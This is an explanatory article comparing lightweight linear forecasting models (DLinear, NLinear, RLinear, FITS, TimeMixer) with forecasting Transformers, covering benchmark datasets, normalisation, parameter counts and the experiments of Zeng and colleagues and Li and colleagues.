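# Lightweight time series forecasting models (FITS, RLinear, TimeMixer) compared with Transformers

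## The forecasting task, the benchmarks and the two kinds of model

Time series forecasting means predicting the future values of a quantity from its past values, such as next week's electricity demand from the demand of recent weeks. In the long-term version, a model must predict hundreds of future values, such as a month of hourly readings. From about 2020, researchers worked on this version mainly with Transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. Then Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that a model with a single layer of weights beat the Transformers of the time on the standard test datasets. A series of very small models followed. RLinear is one linear layer plus a normalisation step. FITS works on the frequencies in a series and has about 10,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns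 in training). TimeMixer uses simple networks to combine copies of a series at several sampling rates. Researchers still disagree about how much of a large forecasting model's size is useful.

### From one long series to training examples

A multivariate series has one channel for each variable, so readings from 321 electricity meters make a series with 321 channels. A forecasting model takes the most recent L time steps of every channel (the look-back window) and predicts the next H steps (the horizon). Most papers test horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

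A model can forecast H values in two ways. An iterated forecaster predicts one step, appends the prediction to its input and repeats, so an early error affects every later step. A direct forecaster outputs all H values in one pass. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts have smaller variance and suit short horizons where the one-step model is very accurate, while direct forecasts do better when H is large. Almost all the models in this literature are direct, so their output layers grow with H.

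Training requires many examples of a past and the future that followed it, but a dataset provides one long series, so researchers slide a window along it one step at a time. With ten values, a look-back of L = 4 and a horizon of H = 2, the first example pairs values 1 to 4 with the target 5 to 6, the second pairs values 2 to 5 with the target 6 to 7, and the fifth and last has the target 9 to 10. The training year of ETTh1, an hourly benchmark dataset, has 8,640 steps and yields 8,449 examples at L = H = 96. (*Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) lists 8,545, which subtracts the look-back but not the horizon.) Both counts overstate how much data there is to learn from, because neighbouring examples share 191 of their 192 steps. Only 45 non-overlapping windows fit in the year, and only six fit at L = H = 720.

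### The datasets

Nearly every paper uses the same eight datasets. The sizes and periods below come from the survey *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* by Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026). Most of the descriptions come from *GatedLinear* (2026), a paper on a linear forecasting model.

| Dataset | Content | Channels | Sampling | Time steps | Dominant period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
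| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, 2016–2018 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 24 steps (day) |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities, sampled more finely | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 96 steps (day) |
| Weather | Meteorological readings at a German research station, 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 144 steps (day) |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 24 steps (day), 168 (week) |
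| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 24 steps (day), 168 (week) |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | none |

The same number of steps covers different lengths of time on different datasets. A horizon of 720 is thirty days on Electricity, seven and a half days on ETTm1 and five days on Weather. A look-back of 96 is four days on Traffic, which is less than the weekly cycle, and under one day on Weather. Exchange has no stable cycle, so it is a useful control for models that rely on one.

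### Splitting, scoring and the simplest baseline

Researchers split each series by date, without shuffling, so that a model never trains on values later than those it is tested on. For most datasets, the first 70% of the steps are for training, the next 10% for validation (choosing when to stop training) and the last 20% for testing. On Electricity that gives 18,412, 2,632 and 5,260 hours. The ETT datasets instead use twelve months for training, four for validation and four for testing, and leave out the remaining months. The look-back window for the first test forecast may come from the end of the validation period, but the forecast's targets must lie in the test period.

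The usual score is mean squared error (MSE) on standardised data. Researchers standardise each channel by subtracting its training-period mean and dividing by its training-period standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a training standard deviation of 4. If the next two true values are 26 and 18 and a model forecasts 24 and 22, its errors are 2 and 4 in the original units, or 0.5 and 1 in standard deviations, and the MSE is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. Researchers report the average over all steps, channels and test windows, often alongside mean absolute error.

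On this scale, a small customer counts as much as a large one, because each has its own standard deviation. A forecaster that always outputs the training mean scores about 1 if the test period resembles the training period, so an MSE of 0.4 means that the model has removed roughly 60% of the variance. Because test periods drift and some series are noisier than others, MSEs on different datasets are hard to compare.

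The simplest sensible competitor is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last observed cycle and has no parameters. If the period is four steps and the last four values were 3, 5, 8 and 4, the forecast for the next six is 3, 5, 8, 4, 3, 5. For a period of w steps the formula is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = x_{t+h-w\lceil h/w\rceil}$$

where t is the last observed step and the brackets round up. Papers on these benchmarks almost never report it, but Ait Yahia and colleagues computed it, with a daily cycle, beside a plain linear model with L = 720. At H = 96 the naive forecast scored 0.512 on ETTh1 against 0.373 for the linear model, 0.321 against 0.133 on Electricity, and 1.217 against 0.385 on Traffic. The Traffic score is worse than a constant forecast would normally get, presumably because a daily copy carries Sunday's traffic into Monday. On Exchange, where the baseline just repeats the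 last value, it won by 0.081 to 0.084. A learned model can thus beat repetition by a wide margin on periodic data and still lose to it on exchange rates.

### What a linear map, an MLP and attention do to a window

A linear map makes each future value a weighted sum of the past values, plus a constant:

$$\hat{y}_h = \sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{hi}\,x_i + b_h$$

The matrix W has one row for each future step and one column for each past step. After training, its weights are the same for every window. The seasonal naive forecast is also a linear map, with a single weight of 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Training can improve on it, for instance by spreading the weight over the same hour of several earlier days so that one odd day matters less. But because the weights are fixed, a linear map cannot give yesterday a large weight in a calm week and a small one in an unusual week.

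A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can, to a limited extent, apply different weights to different input windows. It applies one linear map to the window to get a list of intermediate numbers, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and applies a second linear map to produce the forecast. The function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinear function, the two linear maps would be equivalent to one. ReLU sets different intermediate numbers to zero for different windows, so the weights that contribute to the forecast vary too. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RLinear, also uses an MLP with 512 intermediate numbers as a baseline.

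Attention, the core operation of a Transformer, computes its weights afresh for every window. The model first cuts the window into tokens. A token may be a single time step or a patch of neighbouring steps, as in PatchTST, the Transformer of Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all of them short lists of numbers. The model multiplies each query with every key to get a score for the pair, converts one query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and takes the weighted average of the values:

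$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here d is the length of a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. A token for a Monday morning could draw mostly on earlier Monday mornings in one window and on the previous evening in another. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so Transformers add a code for position to each one. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, and a window of 720 single steps has 518,400 pairs.

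Much of the work on forecasting Transformers between 2020 and 2022 aimed to reduce the computation that attention requires. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) kept only the queries whose attention weights differ most from a uniform average, so computation grew with L log L instead of L², and predicted the whole horizon in one pass. Autoformer (2021) replaced attention with an operation based on the correlation of a series with itself, and split the series into a slow trend and a seasonal remainder inside the network. FEDformer (2022) kept the split but applied attention to a random selection of frequencies, so computation grew in proportion to L. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, credit Informer with standardising the fixed datasets, horizons and error measures, and argue that the field has since come to optimise for small gains under those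 rules.

### Normalising each window

Standardising a channel by its training period does not help when its level later moves. If a customer's consumption has doubled by the test period, the model meets windows unlike any it saw in training. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (2022), uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each look-back window instead, and undoes the step on the forecast:

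$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x\,\frac{f(\tilde{x})-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x$$

The function f is the forecasting model, and α and β are a learned scale and shift. The window 10, 12, 14 has mean 12 and standard deviation 2, so with α = 1 and β = 0 the model receives −1, 0, 1. If it outputs 2 for the next step, the final forecast is 2 × 2 + 12 = 16. The window 110, 112, 114 would give the model the same input and lead to a forecast of 116.

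The learned scale and shift seem unnecessary. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained PatchTST with and without them on three real datasets and a synthetic one. The average improvement over no normalisation was 70.63% with them and 70.62% without. On Traffic, whose levels change little between periods and sensors, normalising each window gave errors 12 to 19% higher than ordinary training-set standardisation. Most recent forecasting models still normalise each window, in part because this makes steady trends easier for a linear model.

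### Two meanings of channel independence

A channel-mixing model reads all channels together and can use one channel's past to forecast another, whereas a channel-independent model forecasts each channel from its own past only. In most papers, including that of Nie and colleagues, "channel-independent" also means that all channels share one set of weights. The code treats a batch of B windows with C channels as B × C separate single-channel windows. The model's size therefore does not depend on the number of channels, and every channel adds training data for the same weights.

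RLinear applies one shared layer to every channel, so it is channel-independent in the common sense. Li and colleagues, however, reserve that label for a variant, RLinear-CI, which trains a separate layer for each channel. "Per-channel weights" is a clearer name for that arrangement. It lets channels with different cycles have different weights, but the model grows with the number of channels, and each layer trains on only one channel's data.

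### Counting parameters

A linear map shared across channels has LH + H parameters, because each of the H outputs has L weights and one constant. That is 9,312 parameters at L = H = 96 and 519,120 at L = H = 720. With separate weights for each of the 321 channels in Electricity, the larger figure becomes 321 × 519,120, or about 167 million. A shared MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units has 721 × 512 + 513 × 720 = 738,512 parameters at L = H = 720.

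A model's parameter count determines how much storage its weights need, but not how much arithmetic it does. Researchers measure arithmetic in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The shared linear map uses each of its 518,400 weights once per channel, so one forecast for all the channels in the Electricity dataset takes about 166 million MACs. Attention applies its weight matrices to every token and also computes a product for every pair of tokens, so two models with the same number of parameters can require very different amounts of computation.

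Parameter counts in the field span more than four orders of magnitude. Ait Yahia and colleagues built the models from their published code and counted, at L = H = 720, 925 parameters for SparseTSF, one of the smallest forecasters, and 39.5 million for PatchTST with the default settings of a common code library. With those settings, PatchTST turns the window into 90 patches of 512 numbers each, and a final linear layer maps all 46,080 numbers to the 720 forecast steps. That layer has 33.2 million of the 39.5 million parameters, while the attention blocks and everything else have about 6.3 million.

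## DLinear and NLinear: the 2022 challenge to forecasting Transformers

By early 2022 several papers had reported large gains from using Transformers for long-horizon forecasting. *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported a 38% gain across six benchmarks. In May 2022 Ailing Zeng, Muxi Chen, Lei Zhang and Qiang Xu questioned whether attention contributed much to these gains. The first version of their paper had one small model, DLinear. In August, according to their code page, *LTSF-Linear* (LTSF stands for long-term time series forecasting), they added two more models, Linear and NLinear, and experiments on why the Transformers did badly. The final version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023.

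### Word order and weak competitors

Zeng and colleagues argue that attention's loss of token order does little harm in language, because words carry meaning by themselves and a sentence usually keeps its meaning when a few words are moved. A single meter reading of 0.7, however, means almost nothing without the readings around it. They accept that position codes and tokens covering several neighbouring steps restore some of the order, but argue that some loss is inevitable.

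"Inevitable" seems too strong. A position code gives a network enough information to reconstruct the order exactly, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained network uses that information well. The paper's measurements are therefore stronger evidence than this argument.

Zeng and colleagues also criticized the baselines used to evaluate Informer. Zhou and colleagues had compared it with ARIMA (a classical statistical model that predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors), recurrent neural networks such as DeepAR, and Prophet, which fits a trend and seasonal curves. According to Zeng and colleagues, all the non-Transformer baselines were iterated forecasters, whereas Informer forecasts directly, so the published gains might come mostly from that difference.

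An experiment in the Informer paper supports the complaint about baselines that feed their own forecasts back in. Zhou and colleagues replaced the one-pass decoder with a step-by-step one and forecast a single channel of ETTh1. At a horizon of 336, the step-by-step decoder had an MSE of 0.201, against 0.207 for the one-pass version, but at 480 it had 0.392 against 0.198. The complaint does not apply to Prophet, which evaluates its fitted curves at future dates and never feeds a forecast back. Prophet still had the largest error in the ETTh1 comparison at 720 steps, 2.735 against Informer's 0.269. Some of the baselines were simply weak. On ETTm2 at a horizon of 96, Wu and colleagues report an MSE of 2.041 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, while Zeng and colleagues measured 0.266 for repeating the last observed value over the whole horizon.

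### Three one-layer models

To separate the effect of attention from that of direct forecasting, Zeng and colleagues chose the simplest available direct forecaster without attention. Their model, Linear, is a linear map with one matrix shared by all channels. It has 32,352 parameters at L = 336 and H = 96.

NLinear adds a small correction for series whose level moves between training and testing. It subtracts the last value of the window from every value, applies the linear map, and adds the last value back:

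$$\hat{y} = W(x - x_L) + x_L$$

NLinear subtracts the last value from the window 20, 22, 21, 24, which leaves −4, −2, −3, 0. If the weights for some future step are 0.5, 0, 0, 0, the layer outputs −2, and adding 24 back gives a forecast of 22. If every value in the window were 100 higher, the forecast would also be 100 higher, at 122. A plain linear map with the same weights would forecast 10 for the original window and 60 for the raised one, an increase of only 50. With all its weights at zero, NLinear repeats the last value, which is a sensible forecast for a series with no pattern. RevIN applies the same idea with the window's mean and standard deviation.

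DLinear borrows the trend split that Wu and colleagues built into Autoformer. A moving average of the window gives the trend, the rest of the window is the seasonal remainder, and each part has its own linear layer:

$$t = \mathrm{AvgPool}(\mathrm{Pad}(x)), \qquad s = x - t, \qquad \hat{y} = W_t\,t + W_s\,s$$

Padding repeats the first and last values so that the trend has as many steps as the window. With a three-step moving average, the window 3, 6, 3, 9 becomes 3, 3, 6, 3, 9, 9 after padding. The trend is then 4, 4, 6, 7, and the remainder is −1, 2, −3, 2.

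Zeng and colleagues compute the trend by averaging over 25 steps. On hourly data this window is about a day, so the average removes most of the daily cycle. The window is only about six hours on ETTm1 and about four on Weather, so the trend on those datasets still contains much of the daily cycle. DLinear has 64,704 parameters at L = 336 and H = 96, twice as many as Linear. But averaging is a linear operation, so the two matrices reduce to one, as Ait Yahia and colleagues note. DLinear can therefore produce only forecasts that Linear could also produce, and the split affects only how training proceeds.

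### The main comparison

Zeng and colleagues tested the three models on the eight usual datasets and on ILI, a weekly series of influenza-like illness. They took most of the Transformer scores from the FEDformer paper. The table gives the MSE of the linear models and of FEDformer, the strongest Transformer in the comparison.

| Dataset | H | Linear | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
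| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Weather | 720 | 0.326 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.403 |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.246 |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.626 |
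| Exchange | 96 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| Exchange | 720 | 0.964 | 1.033 | 0.643 | 1.195 |

On Electricity and Traffic, the three linear models cut FEDformer's error by 15 to 30% and performed almost identically to one another. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, all three performed about the same as FEDformer. The abstract's claim that the linear models win "in all cases" refers to the best of the three in each row of the results table. At 720 steps, Linear had a higher error than FEDformer on ETTh1, and DLinear had a higher error on ETTh2 (0.605 against 0.463). NLinear beat FEDformer in both cases, so subtracting the window's last value mattered more there than splitting out the trend.

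Zeng and colleagues also tested a baseline that repeats the last value. On exchange rates, it beat every Transformer by about 45%. It matched DLinear at 96 steps, and at 720 steps its error of 0.823 was lower than that of Linear or NLinear. DLinear won at 720 steps, but the test period is only 1,517 days and contains just two non-overlapping horizons of that length, so the result may be luck. Repeating the last value works very poorly on periodic data, with an error of 1.588 on Electricity at 96 steps.

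The comparison is also uneven because the linear models read 336 past steps and the Transformers read 96. Zeng and colleagues defend this by saying that most of the Transformers perform best with 96 steps, a claim that their first diagnostic experiment tests.

DLinear is clearly smaller and faster than FEDformer. When forecasting 720 steps from 96 on the Electricity dataset, DLinear has 139,700 parameters and needs about 0.04 billion MACs and 0.4 milliseconds per forecast, while FEDformer has 20.7 million parameters and needs 4.4 billion MACs and about 40 milliseconds.

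### What the Transformers took from their input

A model that extracts useful patterns from past data should improve when it has more of that data. Zeng and colleagues tested this by varying the look-back window from 24 to 720 steps with the forecast horizon fixed at 720. As the window grew, the linear models improved markedly, while the Transformers stayed level or got worse. They attributed the Transformers' results to overfitting noise.

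Zhou and colleagues had found that a longer input did help Informer, though they used one channel of ETTh1 and a smaller network. Lengthening the encoder's input from 336 to 1,440 steps lowered the MSE at H = 336 from 0.249 to 0.216. But the benchmark scores of 2022 came from multivariate runs with short windows, where the linear models had a source of accuracy that the Transformers were not using.

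A related test replaced the latest 96 input steps with the 96 before them and kept the same 720 target steps. FEDformer's error on Electricity rose only from 0.251 to 0.265, and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. Zeng and colleagues concluded that these models pick up only the stable cycle and trend, which a few parameters could represent. The result may reflect the data as much as the models, because on hourly series both windows cover four whole days and start at the same hour. Zeng and colleagues did not run the test on a linear model, so it is unclear how much accuracy any forecaster would lose with the older input.

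If a model relies on the order of its inputs, scrambling them should make its forecasts worse. Zeng and colleagues tested this by either shuffling all the steps in the input window at random or swapping the window's two halves. The table gives the average change in MSE over the four horizons.

| Model | Exchange, shuffled | Exchange, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
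| Linear | +27.3% | +46.8% | +81.1% | +4.8% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | +0.2% | +73.3% | +3.4% |
| Autoformer | +0.1% | +1.1% | +56.9% | +0.5% |
| Informer | −0.1% | −0.2% | +2.0% | +0.2% |

The Exchange results are evidence against the Transformers. The best forecast of an exchange rate is close to its latest value, and a model whose error does not change when that value moves to a random place in the window cannot have been relying on it. Informer's error on ETTh1 was also largely unaffected by shuffling, which is just as bad because that series has a strong daily cycle. The errors of FEDformer and Autoformer on ETTh1, however, rose by more than half under a full shuffle, so these two models did use order where there was a cycle to find. Swapping the halves of the window did not raise any model's error much on ETTh1, probably because each half of a 96-hour window is exactly two days, so every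 reading keeps its hour of the day.

On the unshuffled ETTh1 data in this experiment, FEDformer beat Linear at all four horizons (0.376 against 0.395 at H = 96). In the main comparison, Linear had scored 0.375 at H = 96, level with FEDformer. Linear presumably had a shorter window here. If so, part of its advantage in the main comparison came from reading 336 steps.

The position codes also helped Informer, whose tokens are single time steps. Its error on Traffic rose sharply without them. FEDformer and Autoformer, whose operations act on whole stretches of a series, hardly needed them. Other researchers have since adopted the shuffling test. *From Images to Signals* (2025) uses it to test large image-recognition networks applied to time series. On a dataset of spoken digits, shuffling cut classification accuracy by 84.7% for such a network and by 49.7% for a version with the network removed,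 which suggests that the large network was using the order.

**Taking Informer apart.** Zeng and colleagues then simplified Informer in stages. They replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, next removed everything except the input embedding and the linear layers, and finally dropped the embedding too, which leaves a single linear layer. These are the MSEs at the shortest and longest horizons:

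| Version | Exchange, 96 | Exchange, 720 | ETTh1, 96 | ETTh1, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.847 | 2.478 | 0.865 | 1.181 |
| Linear layers for attention | 1.003 | 2.102 | 0.613 | 0.902 |
| Embedding and linear layers | 0.173 | 2.026 | 0.454 | 1.051 |
| One linear layer | 0.084 | 0.763 | 0.400 | 0.515 |

Error generally fell as parts of Informer were removed, with two exceptions. Removing attention increased error on Exchange at 96 steps, and removing the auxiliary parts increased it on ETTh1 at 720. The large improvement on Exchange at 96 steps, from 1.003 to 0.173, came after attention had already been removed. The results are therefore good evidence that Informer as a whole was a bad fit for these datasets, but weaker evidence that attention was the cause.

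PatchTST, the main architectural reply to Zeng and colleagues, kept attention but changed the tokens. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) cut it down to one layer with 16 to 128 numbers per token and found broadly the same accuracy as the deeper published version. With the same 336-step window as the linear models, this small Transformer scored 0.130 on Electricity, 0.390 on Traffic and 0.148 on Weather at H = 96. All three are better than the 2022 linear scores, though the training details differed and Yıldırım used one random seed. Yıldırım's explanation is that linear models stayed competitive for so long because the rich internal features that Transformers build for language do not improve results on these benchmarks.

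Transformers do badly on small datasets in other fields, so a shortage of data might explain the results. Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer and Autoformer on both the full Traffic training period of about 17 months and a 12-month subset. The shorter set usually gave lower errors. FEDformer's error fell from 0.587 to 0.568 at 96 steps and from 0.626 to 0.592 at 720. They suggest that one complete year has cleaner patterns than a longer period that includes part of a second year. The experiment rules out the idea that a few more months of Traffic data would have substantially improved these models. It is weak evidence about training on thousands of times more data, because 12 months and 17 months are nearly the same amount.

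### Hugging Face's reply

In 2023 Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of Transformer models, responded explicitly to the paper with *Yes, Transformers are Effective for Time Series Forecasting*. The post compares Transformers with DLinear on three of the paper's datasets, but under quite different conditions. The models forecast 24 steps from a 48-step window. The Transformers were small, with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and 16 numbers per token, and DLinear had 4,700 parameters. Each model learned to output a probability distribution, and the Transformers were scored on the median of 100 sampled forecasts.

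Autoformer, trained on one channel at a time with shared weights, had a lower mean absolute scaled error (MASE) than DLinear on three datasets: 0.910 against 0.965 on Traffic, 0.751 against 0.831 on Electricity, and 1.087 against 1.690 on Exchange. MASE divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data, so a score of 1 means an error as large as the naive forecast's.

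In the post's results on Traffic, a plain Transformer did best at 0.876, ahead of Autoformer and Informer (0.924). The versions of the Transformer and Informer that read all 862 channels together scored 1.046 and 1.131, both worse than DLinear.

These results rebut the broad reading of the 2022 paper, that Transformers cannot forecast or that a linear layer always wins. They do not test the narrower claim about horizons of 96 to 720 steps, since no forecast in the post extends past a day on the hourly datasets. The short window also matters a great deal, because two days of hourly traffic do not show whether tomorrow is a Saturday. Hugging Face concedes that a linear model with a long enough window could learn weekends, but adds that monthly or quarterly patterns would need an even longer one. The Transformers did not depend on the window for this because they received calendar features such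 as the day of the week, and the post's code also gives them selected values from before the 48 steps. DLinear received neither the calendar features nor the earlier values.

So the post is best read as evidence for Transformers that use side information, not as evidence that attention extracts more from the past values themselves. Using side information is an advantage in practice, because forecasters nearly always know the date and often know about holidays, prices or the weather forecast. The plain Transformer's win over Informer and Autoformer also fits the suspicion of Zeng and colleagues that the specialised designs of 2020 to 2022 added little.

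### A temperature test without past temperatures

The UrbanAI 2025 Challenge asks entrants to forecast temperatures inside buildings from external variables such as weather and thermostat settings. Gokhman (2025), in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, trained the three linear models and three Transformers on 36,105 examples, each with 96 steps of these variables as input and the next 96 temperatures as the target. The rules barred past temperatures from the input, so no model could extend the temperature curve or repeat its last cycle.

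| Model | Test MAE | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|
| NLinear | 0.246 | 0.522 |
| DLinear | 0.281 | 0.549 |
| Linear | 0.286 | 0.563 |
| Autoformer | 0.360 | 0.737 |
| Transformer | 0.834 | 1.437 |

The plain Transformer clearly overfit. It had the lowest training error, 0.033 against 0.062 for NLinear, but the highest test error, with an MSE of 1.437. A constant forecast of the training average would normally score better than that.

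Hugging Face had expected linear models to struggle with external variables, and here they did not. But the evidence is thin. Because of technical problems, Gokhman evaluated only part of the official test set, and the paper gives no error bars. The test scores listed for Informer match the Transformer's to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. The gap between NLinear and Autoformer is plausible and agrees with the 2022 results on ordinary benchmarks. The size of the Transformer's collapse needs to be confirmed by a second run before anyone relies on it.

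## RLinear: one linear layer with normalisation

The 2022 experiments showed that one linear layer could beat forecasting Transformers, but did not explain why. Li and colleagues investigated the reason in a 2023 paper, which they have since revised under the subtitle "An Investigation on Affine Mapping" (an affine map is a linear map plus a constant). They noticed that most strong forecasters of the time had the same three parts: RevIN; a feature extractor built from attention, MLP or convolution layers; and a final linear layer that produces the forecast. RLinear removes the extractor and keeps the other two parts.

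### The model

RLinear subtracts the mean μ of the look-back window, divides by its standard deviation σ, applies one linear layer and undoes the first two steps. Leaving aside RevIN's learned scale and shift, which make almost no difference, the forecast for step h is

$$\hat{y}_h = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{hi}\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_h\right)+\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{hi}\,(x_i-\mu) + \sigma b_h + \mu$$

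The window 1, 1, 3, 3 has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the layer receives −1, −1, 1, 1. If the weights for some future step are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and the constant is 0.2, the layer outputs 0.7 and the forecast is 2.7. If every value in the window is ten times as large, the layer receives the same input and the forecast is 27.

On the right-hand side, σ cancels everywhere except where it multiplies the constant. Normalisation in RLinear therefore affects the forecast mainly by subtracting the mean. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proves that this subtraction forces the weights on the original values to add up to 1.

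All channels share the layer, so RLinear is the size of Linear plus two RevIN parameters per channel.

Li and colleagues also built RMLP, which puts an MLP with 512 hidden units between RevIN and the linear layer. *Mixture-of-Linear-Experts for Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) describes this MLP as a residual block, meaning the model adds the block's output to its input. At L = H = 336, RMLP has about 458,000 parameters and RLinear about 113,000.

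### Extractors with random weights

To measure what the extractor contributes, Li and colleagues trained four published models twice, once in the normal way and once with the extractor frozen at its random starting weights. The final linear layer was trained both times. The models were PatchTST, the MLP model MTS-Mixers, and two convolutional models, TimesNet and SCINet. The window and the horizon were both 336 steps. Each cell gives the MSE with the extractor trained, then frozen.

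| Model | Extractor | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | attention | 0.431 / 0.429 | 0.331 / 0.328 | 0.366 / 0.371 | 0.276 / 0.280 |
| MTS-Mixers | MLP | 0.414 / 0.423 | 0.353 / 0.351 | 0.378 / 0.377 | 0.291 / 0.282 |
| TimesNet | convolution | 0.493 / 0.428 | 0.358 / 0.342 | 0.406 / 0.384 | 0.304 / 0.306 |
| SCINet | convolution | 0.467 / 0.428 | 0.365 / 0.349 | 0.404 / 0.386 | 0.329 / 0.299 |
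| RLinear | none | 0.420 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.273 |

Freezing lowered the error in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For PatchTST and MTS-Mixers, the differences were mostly 1 or 2% in either direction, but TimesNet and SCINet did much better on ETTh1 with most of their weights left untrained. RLinear beat every frozen model on all four datasets.

A network with a random extractor can still forecast because its final layer can learn to compute the forecast from the extractor's output. The extractor turns the input window into a longer list of numbers and probably loses little information, particularly in PatchTST, where each block adds its input to its output. So the experiment is evidence that training the extractor gains little on the ETT data. The large gaps for the convolutional models are harder to interpret, since Li and colleagues took each model's settings from its original paper, and those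 settings may not suit a 336-step window.

The learned weights are consistent with this account. Li and colleagues plotted them for ETTh1 at L = H = 96. In the MLP model, the weights of the extractor and the final layer both looked chaotic, but their product closely resembled the weights of a single linear layer trained alone. In the attention model, the final layer's weights by themselves resembled those of the single linear layer. The shared pattern had stripes 24 steps apart, which is one day in hourly data.

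Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen in Time*, repeated the test on a PatchTST with five attention blocks, again on ETTh1. With every block frozen, the MSE was 0.378 against 0.376 for the trained model at H = 96, and 0.440 against 0.462 at H = 720. Freezing raised the error more on Weather, where a three-block model with only its middle block frozen scored 0.260 at H = 336, against 0.249 for PatchTST. The same model matched PatchTST on Electricity. According to *Big Models, Small Gains* (2026), Tan and colleagues found a similar result for much larger networks in 2024, when replacing the weights of a language model inside a forecaster with random ones left accuracy largely unchanged.

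### Scores on the benchmarks

The table gives the MSEs of Li and colleagues at L = H = 336. They trained all five models themselves.

| Dataset | RLinear | RMLP | PatchTST | TimesNet | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.441 | 0.431 | 0.493 | 0.439 |
| ETTh2 | 0.325 | 0.353 | 0.331 | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| ETTm1 | 0.370 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.374 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
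| Weather | 0.265 | 0.243 | 0.249 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Electricity | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.169 |

RLinear and PatchTST score within 3% of each other on the four ETT datasets. RLinear is ahead on three, but its lead is too small to mean much. In *FreqLite*, Baig and Gillani (2026) retrained RLinear with the same window and horizon, using three random seeds, and got 0.442 on ETTh1 and 0.369 on ETTh2. Their scores on ETTm1, ETTm2 and Weather were within 0.003 of the originals. Changing the training set-up can therefore move RLinear's score on ETTh1 and ETTh2, the two small hourly datasets, by 5 to 14%, which is more than its lead over PatchTST.

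The gain over DLinear on ETTh2 (0.325 against 0.448) is much larger, and it holds in the re-run, where DLinear scored 0.457. NLinear also beat DLinear on ETTh2 in 2022, so the benefit of removing the window's level is well established on this dataset.

### Why a linear layer can forecast any cycle

Li and colleagues prove that if a series repeats exactly every p steps and the window covers at least one period, some linear map forecasts it without error at any horizon. The proof consists of writing the weights down. For future step j, put a weight of 1 on a single past value and zeros everywhere else:

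$$\hat{y}_j = x_{\,L-kp+1+((j-1)\bmod p)}, \qquad 1\le k\le \lfloor L/p\rfloor$$

Here k is the number of cycles to go back. (Li and colleagues write j mod p, which in one edge case points just outside the window.)

If a series repeats the cycle 2, 7, 4, a window of two cycles contains 2, 7, 4, 2, 7, 4. With k = 1, the first three future steps copy the fourth, fifth and sixth values (2, 7, 4), and the fourth future step copies the fourth value again. With k = 2, the steps copy from the first three values instead, and the forecast is the same.

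For k = 1 this is the seasonal naive forecast, so the theorem alone does not explain any advantage over repetition. The advantage comes from having several solutions. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a sine wave of period 30 and L = H = 90. The window holds three cycles, so there are three copying matrices, each with its ones on diagonals, and any mixture of them whose coefficients sum to 1 forecasts the wave perfectly.

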